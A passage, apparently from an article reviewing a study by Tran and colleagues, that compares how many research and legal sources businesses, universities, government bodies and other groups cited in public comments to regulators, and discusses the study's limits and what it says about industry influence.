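| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*Not a statistically significant difference from businesses.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, and a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Tran and colleagues write that universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. The results support this for research sources. For legal sources, the difference is clear for civil society groups but could be due to chance for universities and government bodies.

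Businesses were also no more likely than other commenters to cite their own work once the researchers had corrected for the number of comparisons. Companies, universities and civil society groups were among the 38 commenters who made 55% of the self-citations.

These results are decent evidence that businesses were not overwhelming regulators with cited research in their comments, but much weaker evidence of how much they supplied in other forms. The researchers left out reports attached to comments, and many of the "websites" that businesses cited could have been technical reports. A company can also describe its own data without citing anything.

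Tran and colleagues also couldn't test whether comments changed the rules, partly because many of the dockets haven't produced any rules. They cite earlier research finding that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Companies can also lobby, testify to Congress and fund academic research, and trade associations may make the legal arguments on their members' behalf.

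Tran and colleagues think the lack of citations conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a possible delaying tactic. The study can't establish that, because it did not record whether a comment supported a rule or whether the company behind it had made such a call. We would also expect few citations from a company that keeps its most important evidence to itself. An agency that wants a developer's test results or usage figures will probably have to require them, because nothing obliges a company to include them in a public comment.
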